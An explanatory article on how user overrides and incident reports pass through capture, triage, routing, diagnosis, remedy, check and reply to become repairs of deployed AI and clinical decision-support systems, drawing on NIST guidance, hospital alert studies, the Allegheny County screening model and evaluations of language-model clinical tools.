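# From user overrides and incident reports to repairs in deployed AI systems

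## How a user's report becomes a repair, and where it gets lost

Fault reporting for deployed AI systems is how a problem noticed in everyday use reaches someone who can fix it. It usually begins when a user rejects the system's recommendation, complains to the organisation running it, or files a formal incident report. None of these acts changes the system, so the report must pass through several people, often in more than one organisation, before a repair is made, and it can get lost with any of them.

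*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why developers' tests before release are not enough. Most of the tests run in controlled settings that leave out much of real use, and an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. So some faults first appear when people are using the system.

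### Overrides, incidents, near misses and flaws

A software company might sell an AI route planner to a courier firm, whose drivers follow the planner's directions. The software company is the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system (the "provider" in EU law). The courier firm is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

An *override* is a user's rejection, correction or interruption of what an AI system recommends or does, such as when a route planner recommends a left turn and the driver goes straight on. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that users reject. An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, such as a van striking a low bridge on a route the planner chose. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm, such as when the van's driver sees the height sign and brakes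 in time.

Both events stem from a *flaw*, meaning a condition or behaviour of a system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. Here the planner doesn't account for bridge heights on recently renumbered roads, which allows a breach of the courier firm's rule against sending tall vans under low bridges. *Post-deployment monitoring* means tracking how a system behaves and what it causes once it is in use. For example, the developer might count each week how often drivers leave the suggested route.

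Flaws, incidents and overrides don't always occur together. Route-planning software can contain a flaw for months before any van hits a bridge, and drivers who want to stop for lunch can override the planner all day even when it has no flaw.

An override also repairs very little. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects or stops a single output, from systemic oversight, where people retrain or redesign the system or change how others use it. In their example, a radiologist spots a wrong finding from an AI tool that reads scans and corrects the report for that patient. A clinical safety officer looks for a pattern across many patients, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. The radiologist's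 correction protects one patient, and protecting later patients depends on word of it reaching the safety officer, the committee and the vendor.

### Seven steps from report to repair

To lead to a repair that the user hears about, a report has to pass through capture, triage, routing, diagnosis, remedy, check and reply. A *closed loop* means that the report has led to a decision, somebody has checked any remedy, and the reporter knows the outcome. A deliberate decision to change nothing can also close the loop, if someone tells the reporter. A *lost report* is one that never reached anybody able to act on it, or that somebody dropped without making a decision.

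**Capture** means making a record of the event, and it depends on both the user and whoever designed the means of reporting. The user needs to know that she can report and where. The record needs enough detail for a stranger to reconstruct the event, including the input, the output, the time and the software version. Most losses at this step leave no record because the user carries on without reporting. In other cases the record is incomplete. For example, a route planner logs that the driver went straight on but has no field for her reason.

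*Triage* means sorting reports by urgency and kind, and deciding which to investigate. The support desk or safety team doing this needs to know how bad the outcome could have been and whether others have reported the same thing. Near misses are easily passed over because nobody got hurt. Ten reports of one flaw may also look like ten small complaints if a different person reads each one. Free text is especially easy to overlook. Hospital staff, for instance, type comments when they override an alert, but these comments have no effect unless someone is assigned to read them.

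*Routing* passes the report to the person or body with the authority and means to act on it. The sender must know which organisation controls the faulty part. The courier firm's dispatcher can tell drivers to avoid the bridge, but she cannot alter the planner, and if she has no contact at the developer, the report goes no further. The matter may still look resolved, because the drivers now know about the bridge. The law also requires some incidents to be reported to a public authority.

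At *diagnosis*, engineers or investigators look for the cause. They need logs, the software version and often a conversation with the reporter. Reports lost at this stage are usually closed as impossible to reproduce, which is a weak reason when a system's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose the planner makes its mistake on one run in twenty. An engineer who repeats the trip ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). She would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

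A *remedy* is the change made in response, such as a software fix, a rollback to an earlier version or a limit on use. Someone with a budget has to approve it. Gaube and colleagues give two conditions for being able to intervene. The person must be capable of acting, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible given its cost, effort and risk. A report can therefore fail even when the cause is fully understood, because the fix ranks below new features on the engineers' list. It can also fail after the engineers have written the fix, if the courier firm keeps running the old version.

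The *check* tests whether the fault has stopped after a remedy. Whoever runs it needs to know how often the fault occurred before and under what conditions. Ten clean runs prove little for the one-in-twenty fault, because it could easily fail to appear in ten runs even without a fix. Often nobody tests at all, and the team takes a lack of new reports as proof, though users also stop reporting when they have given up.

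The last step is the *reply*, in which someone tells the reporter what happened. This is usually left to the deployer, who knows the driver's name but may not know what the engineers decided. If the developer opened its own ticket without recording the courier firm's reference number, nobody can match the repair to the person who asked for it.

### An invented example: 1,000 faults

Losses compound from one step to the next. In this invented example, in which all the rates are also invented, drivers notice 1,000 faults in the route planner over a year, and only a share of them gets through each step. The last column shows the number of confirmed repairs if that step's rate rose by ten percentage points and the others stayed the same.

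| Step | Share that gets through | Faults left | Confirmed repairs if this rate rose by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 20% | 200 | 40.5 |
| Triage | 50% | 100 | 32.4 |
| Routing | 60% | 60 | 31.5 |
| Diagnosis | 75% | 45 | 30.6 |
| Remedy | 80% | 36 | 30.4 |
| Check | 75% | 27 | 30.6 |
| Reply | 33% | 9 | 27.0 |

Engineers change something for 36 of the 1,000 faults, tests confirm that 27 of those have stopped, and nine drivers hear about it. Only the capture rate of 20% looks shockingly low, and even that may not be far-fetched. *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* cites a US survey in which around 35% of physicians and nurses admitted to reporting fewer than a fifth of the medication errors they noticed.

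On these numbers, capture is the step to improve first, because a ten-point gain raises the final count most where the rate is lowest. Going from 20% to 30% raises the count by half, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth.

That answer depends on whether the later steps can handle the extra reports. Suppose the support desk has time to pass on only 100 reports a year. Doubling capture then sends it 400 reports instead of 200, but it still passes on 100, so the firm makes the same 27 repairs and has a longer queue. In that case, the firm should spend the money on the desk.

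The example also assumes that only one driver notices each fault. If ten drivers meet the same fault and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 89%. Weak capture therefore matters much less for common faults than for rare ones. Extra reporters do not help with routing in the same way, because all ten reports can go to the same wrong mailbox.

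Replying to drivers adds no repairs within the year, but it may well affect the next year's total. If drivers who hear nothing become less willing to report, and the capture rate falls from 20% to 15%, repairs would drop from 27 to about 20.

### What reports add to automated monitoring, and what they miss

Automated monitoring might avoid most of these problems because it doesn't depend on a driver's willingness to report, but it tracks only what somebody decided to measure. A report can describe a kind of fault for which no measure exists yet. For example, a developer that tracks only late deliveries and departures from the route will not learn that the planner sends vans past a school gate at closing time, which a driver would notice on the first afternoon. Practitioners at the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was often unclear what to monitor, and they worried about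 the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get.

*Feedback + Control*, a chapter of the design guidebook from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, distinguishes explicit feedback, which users give deliberately, from implicit feedback, which comes from logs of their behaviour, such as how often they reject a recommendation. Overrides fall somewhere between the two. Implicit feedback takes no effort from the user but is hard to interpret. If a driver leaves a suggested route, for example, the log doesn't show whether they were avoiding a low bridge or going to buy lunch.

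User reports also miss some failures. A person who asks a chatbot a question because she does not know the answer will have trouble noticing a wrong one. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool sees only her own rejection, not whether the tool rejects people like her more often than others. Rao and colleagues raise this problem for incident databases in general, citing earlier work on harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any individual case.

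Some users see the fault but don't report it, because reporting takes too long or they don't know they can. Those who do report it are an unrepresentative sample. Workshop attendees expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys, and Microsoft warns, in its design pattern for collecting explicit feedback, that users with moderate views tend not to respond. A count of complaints is therefore a poor estimate of how common a fault is. The count can double because the fault got worse, the product gained users, or a designer made the report button bigger.

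Reports and logs are more useful together than alone. After one driver complains about a renumbered road, the developer knows what to look for and can use the logs to count the other vans the planner sent down such roads, including those whose drivers never reported a problem.

### What NIST asks for, and the gaps it found

The main US guidance on handling such signals is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and now being revised by NIST. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the outcomes an organisation should aim for under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Manage 4 deals with systems already in use. Manage 4.1 calls for monitoring plans that include ways of "capturing and evaluating input from users", along with appeal (asking for an outcome to be reconsidered), override (setting it aside on the spot), incident response, recovery, change management and the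 retirement of systems. Under Manage 4.2, organisations build measurable improvement work into system updates and regularly consult the people concerned. Manage 4.3 covers telling those people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and documenting the process for tracking and responding to incidents and errors.

That part of the framework includes most of the seven steps. Under Measure 3.3, elsewhere in the framework, organisations should also use problem reports and appeals from users when they evaluate their systems, which would combine reports with automated measures.

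Manage 4, however, sets no deadline for answering a report and no threshold for investigating one, and it leaves each organisation to decide who does what. NIST's companion Playbook of suggested actions is more specific. It proposes a database of reported errors, near misses and incidents, with dates, numbers of reports, severity and responses. It also proposes a database of system changes, with the reason for each change and how staff tested it. An organisation that linked the two could look up which report led to which repair. The Playbook also suggests recording whether an error has been repaired and how the repair can reach everyone affected, and verifying that the staff who identify complex or emerging risks are "properly resourced and empowered".

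For NIST's March 2026 report AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They found no settled guidance on reporting incidents and flaws or on responding to them. One workshop attendee said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Another asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Developers often do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and passes on what it learns. Attendees also complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents, and the review found too little research on feedback loops between people and AI systems.

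Attendees also left open who has to put things right after an incident, and who has the power to act on a problem that monitoring detects. Specialists were still asking these questions about products already in wide use. The quotations come from anonymous notes, so we can learn from them what practitioners find unclear, but not how many reports go missing as a result.

Other reports from 2026 describe similar problems. The Future Society (2026), reporting on a roundtable in Athens, listed late detection, fragmented accountability and response capacity that exists "on paper only" among its main findings. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence", still left the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users for future work.

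### How design guides handle the reply

Product designers have thought more about how to reply to feedback than about how to route it. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control* gives five sample messages for an app for runners, in rising order of commitment. The first, "Thanks for your feedback", doesn't indicate what will change or when. The second and third promise to improve future recommendations, first for everyone and then for this user. The fourth says that the runner's next route will have no hills, and the fifth says that her recommendations have already been updated and she can look at them now. Google PAIR recommends the specific messages, but only where the product can keep the promise on time.

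Google PAIR's *Let users give feedback* advises designers to thank users and tell them how their feedback will benefit them, because users who learn this are more likely to give feedback again. Microsoft's pattern similarly asks designers to consider how to tell users that their feedback arrived, how the company will use it, and whether it changes anything immediately. For open-ended comments that software cannot interpret, Microsoft tells teams to set up a process for reading and using them.

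Google PAIR also describes how a "show less of this" button can unintentionally mislead users. The button may only filter what appears on the screen without changing the model, which confuses and frustrates users who expect the system to learn.

This advice suits music and running routes, where a system can respond within seconds. A safety fault may take weeks to diagnose, so the first message can honestly say only that somebody will look into it. The driver who reported the bridge needs a second message after the check, which the firm can send only if it has kept her name attached to the report throughout.

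### Why people stop reporting

Health care offers the fullest evidence on what happens when people report a problem but never hear what was done about it. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a 2025 review of the English National Health Service, cites a survey of staff who had previously filed an incident report. Only 28% had received feedback on the action taken. 33% felt that the main problem had been resolved, so at least one in twenty believed this without having received that feedback. Sixty percent had seen similar incidents happen again.

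Staff in different countries describe the effect of getting no feedback in similar terms. In *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a 2026 study of South African public hospitals, a doctor said there was little motivation to fill in the forms because junior doctors never learned whether the forms did any good. A midwife in *Beyond the report*, a 2026 study of maternity services, had often written recommendations in the box provided and could not recall a single response. Clinicians there also resented stock answers such as "we are recruiting", so an uninformative reply may not help much.

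Long and complicated forms also deter people from reporting. In the Kuwaiti survey, 77.4% of health-care staff had filed no incident report in the previous year. Lack of feedback discouraged 31.3%, and the forms discouraged 30.3%. All of this rests on what people say about their own motives, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which only some wards got replies. Still, the accounts agree with each other and fit the reason Google PAIR gives for its advice.

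Fear also keeps people from reporting, and better replies will not remove it. A driver who reports that she overrode the planner is also telling her employer that she left her assigned route. Hospital staff are in a similar position. *Pathway to Excellence Designation, Nurse Work Environment, and Hospital Quality and Safety* (2026) links fear of repercussions to hospital leaders' direct review of most reports. In a 2024 survey of surgeons, *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, only 20% of the trainees who responded felt that those in authority were open to staff's concerns about patient safety.

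Anonymous reporting is hard to sustain. According to the surgeons' survey, once an investigation starts, the details can reveal who was involved. Full anonymity also breaks two of the seven steps, because an investigator cannot question an unknown reporter or tell her the result. Confidential reporting makes both steps possible, because the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it from everyone else. However, the reporter has to trust the recipient, which is difficult when the recipient can also discipline her.

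Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does. NASA's analysts can call a reporter for details before removing her name from the record, and they return the slip that identifies her as a receipt. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It is hard to say how much of the scheme's success comes from confidentiality and how much from the independent recipient, because pilots got both at once. A drawback of this independence is that NASA cannot order an airline or aircraft maker to change anything, so it has to pass its warnings on to those who can.

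## Hospital alerts: override comments that nobody was assigned to read

When a computer alert gave bad advice, clinicians at a group of Boston hospitals often typed a complaint into a box on the alert. The hospitals had assigned nobody to read these complaints, whereas NASA has analysts whose job is to read the reports pilots send.

### How an alert works

The alerts appear in the electronic health record, the software in which hospital staff look up test results, write notes and order drugs. Most follow fixed rules that a person wrote, not a model that learned from data. A rule might show a warning if the patient takes digoxin, a heart drug, and the latest potassium result is below 3.0. The rule *fires*, meaning it shows its alert, each time a patient's record meets the condition. An interruptive alert blocks the clinician's work until she responds.

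In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how primary care doctors responded to their alert. It appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and it proposed a drug order. The doctor could accept the order, postpone the alert to the next visit, or override it by picking a reason from a list, which included an "other" option with space for a typed comment. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts, and the most common reason they gave was that they would measure the blood pressure again.

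The 98 typed comments included both explanations of decisions about individual patients and requests to change the software, all entered in the same box. One doctor wrote "Angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had once reacted to the proposed type of drug with a dangerous swelling. Another wrote "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". BPA stands for BestPractice Advisory, the name that Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, gives its alerts.

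Hospitals provide that box so that an audit can later show why a clinician disregarded a warning. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) points out that clinicians often write in such fields as if to a particular person, but the software doesn't send the text to anyone. Of the seven steps from report to repair, the hospitals completed capture but never began triage.

### What a student researcher found

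The Boston hospitals belonged to Partners HealthCare, now called Mass General Brigham. Dinesh Banjara, a student researcher there, happened to notice while reviewing overrides that some comments sounded angry at the alerts. Aaron and colleagues investigated whether the anger was justified.

The study covered alerts that clinicians saw between May 2015 and March 2017. Of the 282 rules that fired at least once, 120 drew ten or more comments each, for a total of 36,369 comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer called a rule broken if it had fired at least once against its own stated logic, and improvable if the logic left out something important in the chart. A second reviewer then reviewed the findings.

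The reviewers judged 62 rules broken, 13 improvable and 45 sound. The 75 faulty rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 26.6% of all rules in use. A rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. But the reviewers did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, so the true number of faulty rules is probably higher.

Three of the rules show how much a comment can help with diagnosis:

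- The digoxin rule above misfired when the potassium field contained text instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", a laboratory's note that the blood cells in the sample had burst. One clinician had objected that the patient's potassium was 4.3.
- Another rule recommended beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, to patients who already took one called carvedilol. The drug database filed carvedilol under "alpha/beta blocker", a class missing from the rule. Comments included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid".
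- A third rule asked for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, even if they used it only as eye drops, which don't require the test. "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" wrote one user.

For carvedilol and cyclosporine, the angry comment nearly stated the cause. An engineer watching only for sudden changes in how often a rule fires could have missed both faults, because a rule that has been wrong since its first day may fire at a steady rate.

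It was harder to tell whether the repairs worked. The digoxin alert fell from 977 firings a week to 474 after the hospitals' team changed the rule to require a numeric potassium result below 3.0. Taken literally, that change went too far, because according to its own text the alert should also appear when a patient has had no potassium test for 90 days. A falling count can mean fewer false alarms or more missed warnings, so a full check would also try the rule on patients who ought to trigger it. The team had already corrected the carvedilol rule and made several other changes to it, and nobody could separate their effects. The cyclosporine alert fired about as often after its repair as before, perhaps because few of the alerts had concerned eye drops or because the repair failed.

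### Which comments to read first

To spare reviewers from reading 36,369 comments in order, Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking the most suspicious rules first. The simplest ranked rules by comments per firing. Another used a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested annoyance, and ranked rules by the share of their comments that contained any of these. The researchers started the list with a few terms, read the comments that matched, added new expressions they found there, and dropped any that matched too many calm comments.

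The third method was a Naïve Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program. A researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and the program learned which words and pairs of words went with each label. It then ranked rules by the share of their comments that it flagged.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per firing | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
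| Annoyed words | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naïve Bayes classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

"Faulty" here covers both broken and improvable rules. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than a random order. Most of the 120 rules were faulty, so 20 picked at random would include about 12 or 13 faulty ones.

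The number of comments was therefore a misleading guide for choosing the top 20, probably because clinicians also comment when an alert is working properly. For example, they may comment on a flu vaccine reminder whenever a patient declines. The content of the comments was far more informative than their number, and a list of words expressing annoyance did nearly as well as the classifier with much less labelling.

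The reviewers found the faults by following up comments, so a rule that misfired without anyone complaining counted as sound in these scores. The rankings are good at finding faults that users describe, but we can't tell from the study how well they find other faults.

The comments averaged 25 characters, short enough for people to read them all, so in the end the hospitals didn't need a filter. The team that maintains the rules now gets a daily email that lists every comment from the previous 24 hours and highlights those expressing annoyance.

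### Making the comments somebody's job

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways clinicians could comment on alerts at Mass General Brigham and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between January 2019 and June 2022. They could leave an override comment, as before. They could also click on a smiling, neutral or frowning face in the corner of the alert, which opened a window for a message and automatically attached the details of the case.

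Clinicians left 623,270 override comments but only 2,639 messages through the faces, a ratio of 236 to one. Rubins and colleagues suspect that clinicians use the override box more because it is already part of their work. Messages sent through the faces more often concern something that needs changing, because the link is clearly labelled as feedback. About two-thirds of the 6,028 face ratings at Mass General Brigham came without a message, and the team investigated none of these because it could not tell what had annoyed the user.

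Every night a database query collects the previous day's override comments, and software marks those that express annoyance. Analysts and clinicians on the alert team review the comments each working day. At Mass General Brigham this takes about an hour, plus up to half an hour for cases that need a closer look. Its hospitals collected 393,444 comments over the period, or roughly 440 per working day, so an hour allows about eight seconds for each. That is enough time to read 25 characters but not to open a chart, so reviewers have to decide quickly which comments need more attention.

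The two routes also differ in who gets an answer. The teams try to reply to everyone who sends a message through the faces, telling them what the investigation found and what will happen next. They write to the author of an override comment only if they need more information or want to explain the alert, so most people who use this busier route probably never hear back. Rubins and colleagues report that users who get a reply are often grateful, but don't measure whether those users go on to report more.

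Daily reading also turned up messages meant for somebody else. When an alert warned that a patient due for an MRI scan had a metal implant, some clinicians typed "implant is MRI compatible" or "please discuss with patient". The radiology staff never saw these notes, which went to the alert team a day later. The team had no capacity to redirect them to the right clinician. A few users typed their passwords into the comment box, apparently mistaking it for a login field, and the team had to add a filter to keep the passwords out of the email.

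Some hospitals have few override comments worth reading. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found free text on fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of that text consisted of meaningless characters such as "CCCC". If staff have learned to see the comment box as only an obstacle, assigning someone to read the comments will achieve little until staff have a reason to write useful ones.

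### An alert for every adult, and a missing beta blocker

One of the two hospital systems had an alert to warn anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, drugs that can interact with those used in anaesthesia. To make it easy to get a screenshot for a document about the alert, staff changed the rule to fire for every patient over 18. Someone then moved the altered rule into the live system by mistake.

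Frowning faces started arriving within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the rule within four hours of the mistaken release, by which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 encounters a day. The repair was quick because the frowning faces went straight to people who could edit the rule. Reports of the same error also came more slowly through the ordinary IT help desk, a route that Rubins and colleagues say could have taken hours or a whole day to reach the team. The nightly email would not have arrived until the next morning.

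The other repair began with a single override comment. An alert warned anaesthetists when a patient having heart bypass surgery had received no beta blocker in the previous 24 hours, and one user replied that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The team checked the chart and found two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. After they added it, the alert fired 97% less often. If the corrected rule is right, nearly all the earlier warnings were false.

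Carvedilol had already caused the same trouble in one of the rules Aaron and colleagues examined, and Rubins and colleagues call its absence from such lists a frequent problem. Fixing one rule doesn't fix others that use a similar list. A team that finds an error like this should check its other rules for the same error instead of waiting for someone to complain about each.

Some repairs don't change how often an alert fires, so counting alerts can't show whether they worked. When one site introduced eight alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, clinicians kept writing that their patients weren't septic and that they couldn't see why the alerts had appeared. The team added the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results behind each warning. The alerts fired as often as before, and the only evidence that the change helped is that clinicians said it did. A survey or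 a comparison of treatment times would have been a better check.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Counting overrides is much easier than reading comments, and it helps show where to look. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports override counts from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, for January to June 2023. Of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. The researchers asked a panel of more than 30 clinicians, pharmacists, managers and technical staff why people were overriding these 11.

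Eight of the 11 alerts had steady counts, with override rates between 86% and 99%, and the panel's explanations for them had little in common. A reminder to verify the drugs a patient took at home was overridden 99% of the time, partly because it appeared when doctors opened the drug list before the pharmacist had finished with it. An alert about suicidal thoughts was overridden 98% of the time. It relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list rather than on the reason for admission. Four of the eight existed to meet regulatory requirements, so a hospital may have to keep them however often nurses dismiss them.

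The other three alerts had risen sharply. One warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one location, and it came to account for almost 10% of all overridden alerts, yet the expert panel didn't recognise it. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to it during the period.

Interviews with clinical staff and managers were more useful. Around the time of the jump, the Mayo Clinic had replaced universal masking for COVID-19 with masking only around high-risk patients. The alert began as a surveillance tool for infection-control administrators, and someone later extended it to interrupt bedside nurses. Many of the nurses at this location were new, and they felt that checking isolation rules was not their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to the administrators,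 without interrupting them, but they give no later count to show whether this worked. They also found it unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for an alert once it was in use, which may explain why nobody had adjusted this one when the masking policy changed.

So an override rate of around 95% can come from bad timing, an unsuitable trigger, a regulation or a new masking policy. Even if someone could sort all advice neatly into right and wrong, the rate would combine three separate quantities. Let *w* be the share of advice that is wrong, *a* the share of wrong advice that users reject, and *b* the share of right advice that they reject. The override rate is then

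*R = w × a + (1 − w) × b*

An override rate doesn't show how often a tool is wrong. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and its users reject 75% of the wrong advice and 25% of the right advice. The override rate is 7.5% + 22.5% = 30%. A much worse tool that is wrong half the time has the same rate if its users reject half of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice, since 25% + 5% = 30%. To tell the two tools apart, someone has to check a sample of the advice, including advice that users accepted. Counts of how often people interrupt a coding agent have the same limitation.

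A user who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. In the kidney disease trial, doctors who saw the alert placed orders that matched its recommendation for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who didn't see it. Many of the doctors who saw the alert dismissed it and placed the order elsewhere in the record. Samal and colleagues think the suggestion may have influenced them anyway.

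Override rates are most useful for triage. A team can start with the few alerts that have very high override counts, or with one whose count suddenly jumps, but it needs the comments and interviews to find out what is wrong.

### Summarising the comments with language models

A language model can do some of the reading if it takes too long. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt, where clinicians had written 85,886 comments in a year. They asked it for the main reasons people gave for rejecting each alert. Two physicians wrote their own summaries of the same comments, and five specialists then rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which were GPT-4's.

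GPT-4 scored 3.4 for completeness, against 2.7 for the physicians. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy. For usefulness, GPT-4 scored 4.0 and the physicians 3.9. That difference missed the study's own threshold for statistical significance, although the abstract calls it significant. One alert recommended preventing blood clots in patients who might be lying still for long periods. Comments such as "patient up and walking" gave a good reason to override it. GPT-4 listed this reason, but one physician left it out, and the other misread "ambulatory", meaning able to walk, as the name of an outpatient clinic.

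But some of GPT-4's categories were too vague to act on. An engineer can't work out what to change from "specific medical circumstances", but can from one physician's comment that the time check in a blood-test alert was inaccurate. Grouping comments by common themes could also hide the most valuable one. The beta-blocker repair began with a single comment, which a summary might put under "already treated" with dozens of routine ones. A better prompt would have the model flag and quote in full any comment that claims an alert is factually wrong, even if only one person makes the claim.

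Liu and colleagues estimated that, at November 2023 prices, GPT-4 Turbo could summarise a year of comments on 195 alerts for $8.17, so cost is hardly an obstacle. Most of the work comes afterwards, when someone must open charts, find the cause and change the rule. The study didn't test whether the summaries led to any repairs, so it gives no reason to think that a team without time to investigate would fix more alerts by using them.

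Newer work covers alerts from predictive models. Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, studied 778 free-text entries from a Stanford pilot. In the pilot, a high score on the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts that a patient is about to get worse, brought doctors and nurses together at the bedside. Staff used a form to record why the patient was deteriorating and what the team would do. ChatGPT, using GPT-5, put 82% to 83% of entries in the same category as a human coder did.

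In some of the entries that fitted no existing category, staff reported errors or asked for data to be corrected. The form had no option for "the score is wrong", so they put that under "other", where a hospital that reads only the tick-boxes would miss it.

### When the advice comes from a statistical model

The Boston and Nashville teams repaired only fixed rules. A clinician could see in the chart that the patient was already taking carvedilol, and an analyst could open the rule and see that carvedilol was missing. Users have much less to point to when a learned model is wrong. Rubins and colleagues left predictive models out of their study because the hospitals hadn't yet set up an equivalent way to collect feedback on them.

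In an older case from outside medicine, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a model in August 2016 that scored each call from 1 to 20, using the family's records from several public services. The score estimated the risk of events such as the child's removal from home. Call workers decided whether to send each case for investigation. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the software marked the case as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

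Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault sometimes made database queries return zeros for information the county held, and the model used those zeros in its calculations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with what workers had seen and done up to December 2017.

Workers had noticed some of the scoring errors. They sent on for investigation 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those that the corrected score would not have marked. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they sent on almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families sent on whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.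 This suggests that the workers' doubts were well founded.

This is good evidence that people can correct a faulty model in individual cases, although the workers still followed more than half of the mistaken mandatory flags. "Mistaken" means only that the score differed from what the model would have calculated with the right data. Even with the right data, the model could be wrong about a family. The workers also had advantages that users of other systems may lack. They heard the calls, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before they had the model.

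None of this repaired the database queries. Workers had been making up for the fault case by case, but the county discovered it only some time after deployment. A worker who thinks a family is at greater risk than a score of 12 suggests can't tell a calculation error from an ordinary difference of opinion. Because the model was supposed to be only one consideration among several, she has no particular reason to report the disagreement, and a list of her overrides wouldn't show the zeros in the database.

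De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the fault if the screen had shown the information behind each score. A worker who sees "previous referrals: 0" beside a family she remembers from last year can report something specific, as a doctor does by writing "on carvedilol". The researchers also warn that workers might trust the displayed figures, stop checking the original records, and miss errors that they now catch.

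### Overrides of newer AI systems

More recent studies of learned models suggest that the people in Allegheny County may have been unusually good at resisting wrong advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of its responses and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in another 42. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result, but a developer relying on overrides would have missed most of these errors.

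The times that clinicians ignored the tool would not have been much of a guide to the harmful responses either. Clinicians changed nothing in their notes after 917 of the responses. Even if all 115 harmful responses had been among those 917, they would have made up only about an eighth of them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a similar pattern in a 2026 experiment. On questions where the model was unsure, people who saw its two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Of those who rejected a wrong suggestion, only 28.9% found the right answer.

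People also override good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made a diagnosis from images of the ear, then saw the AI's. They disagreed with it in 499 cases and still rejected its advice in 104 of them. Their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of those 104. A developer who trained the model on these answers as corrections would be teaching it a wrong diagnosis about two times in three.

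The design of the screen can also change the override rate. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several ways of presenting a language model's diagnosis to physicians. When the model was wrong, physicians followed it in 63% to 80% of cases if it listed possible diagnoses, but in only 25% to 31% if it gave its standard answer. A company that switched from the standard answer to the list could see its override rate fall sharply while its users made more mistakes.

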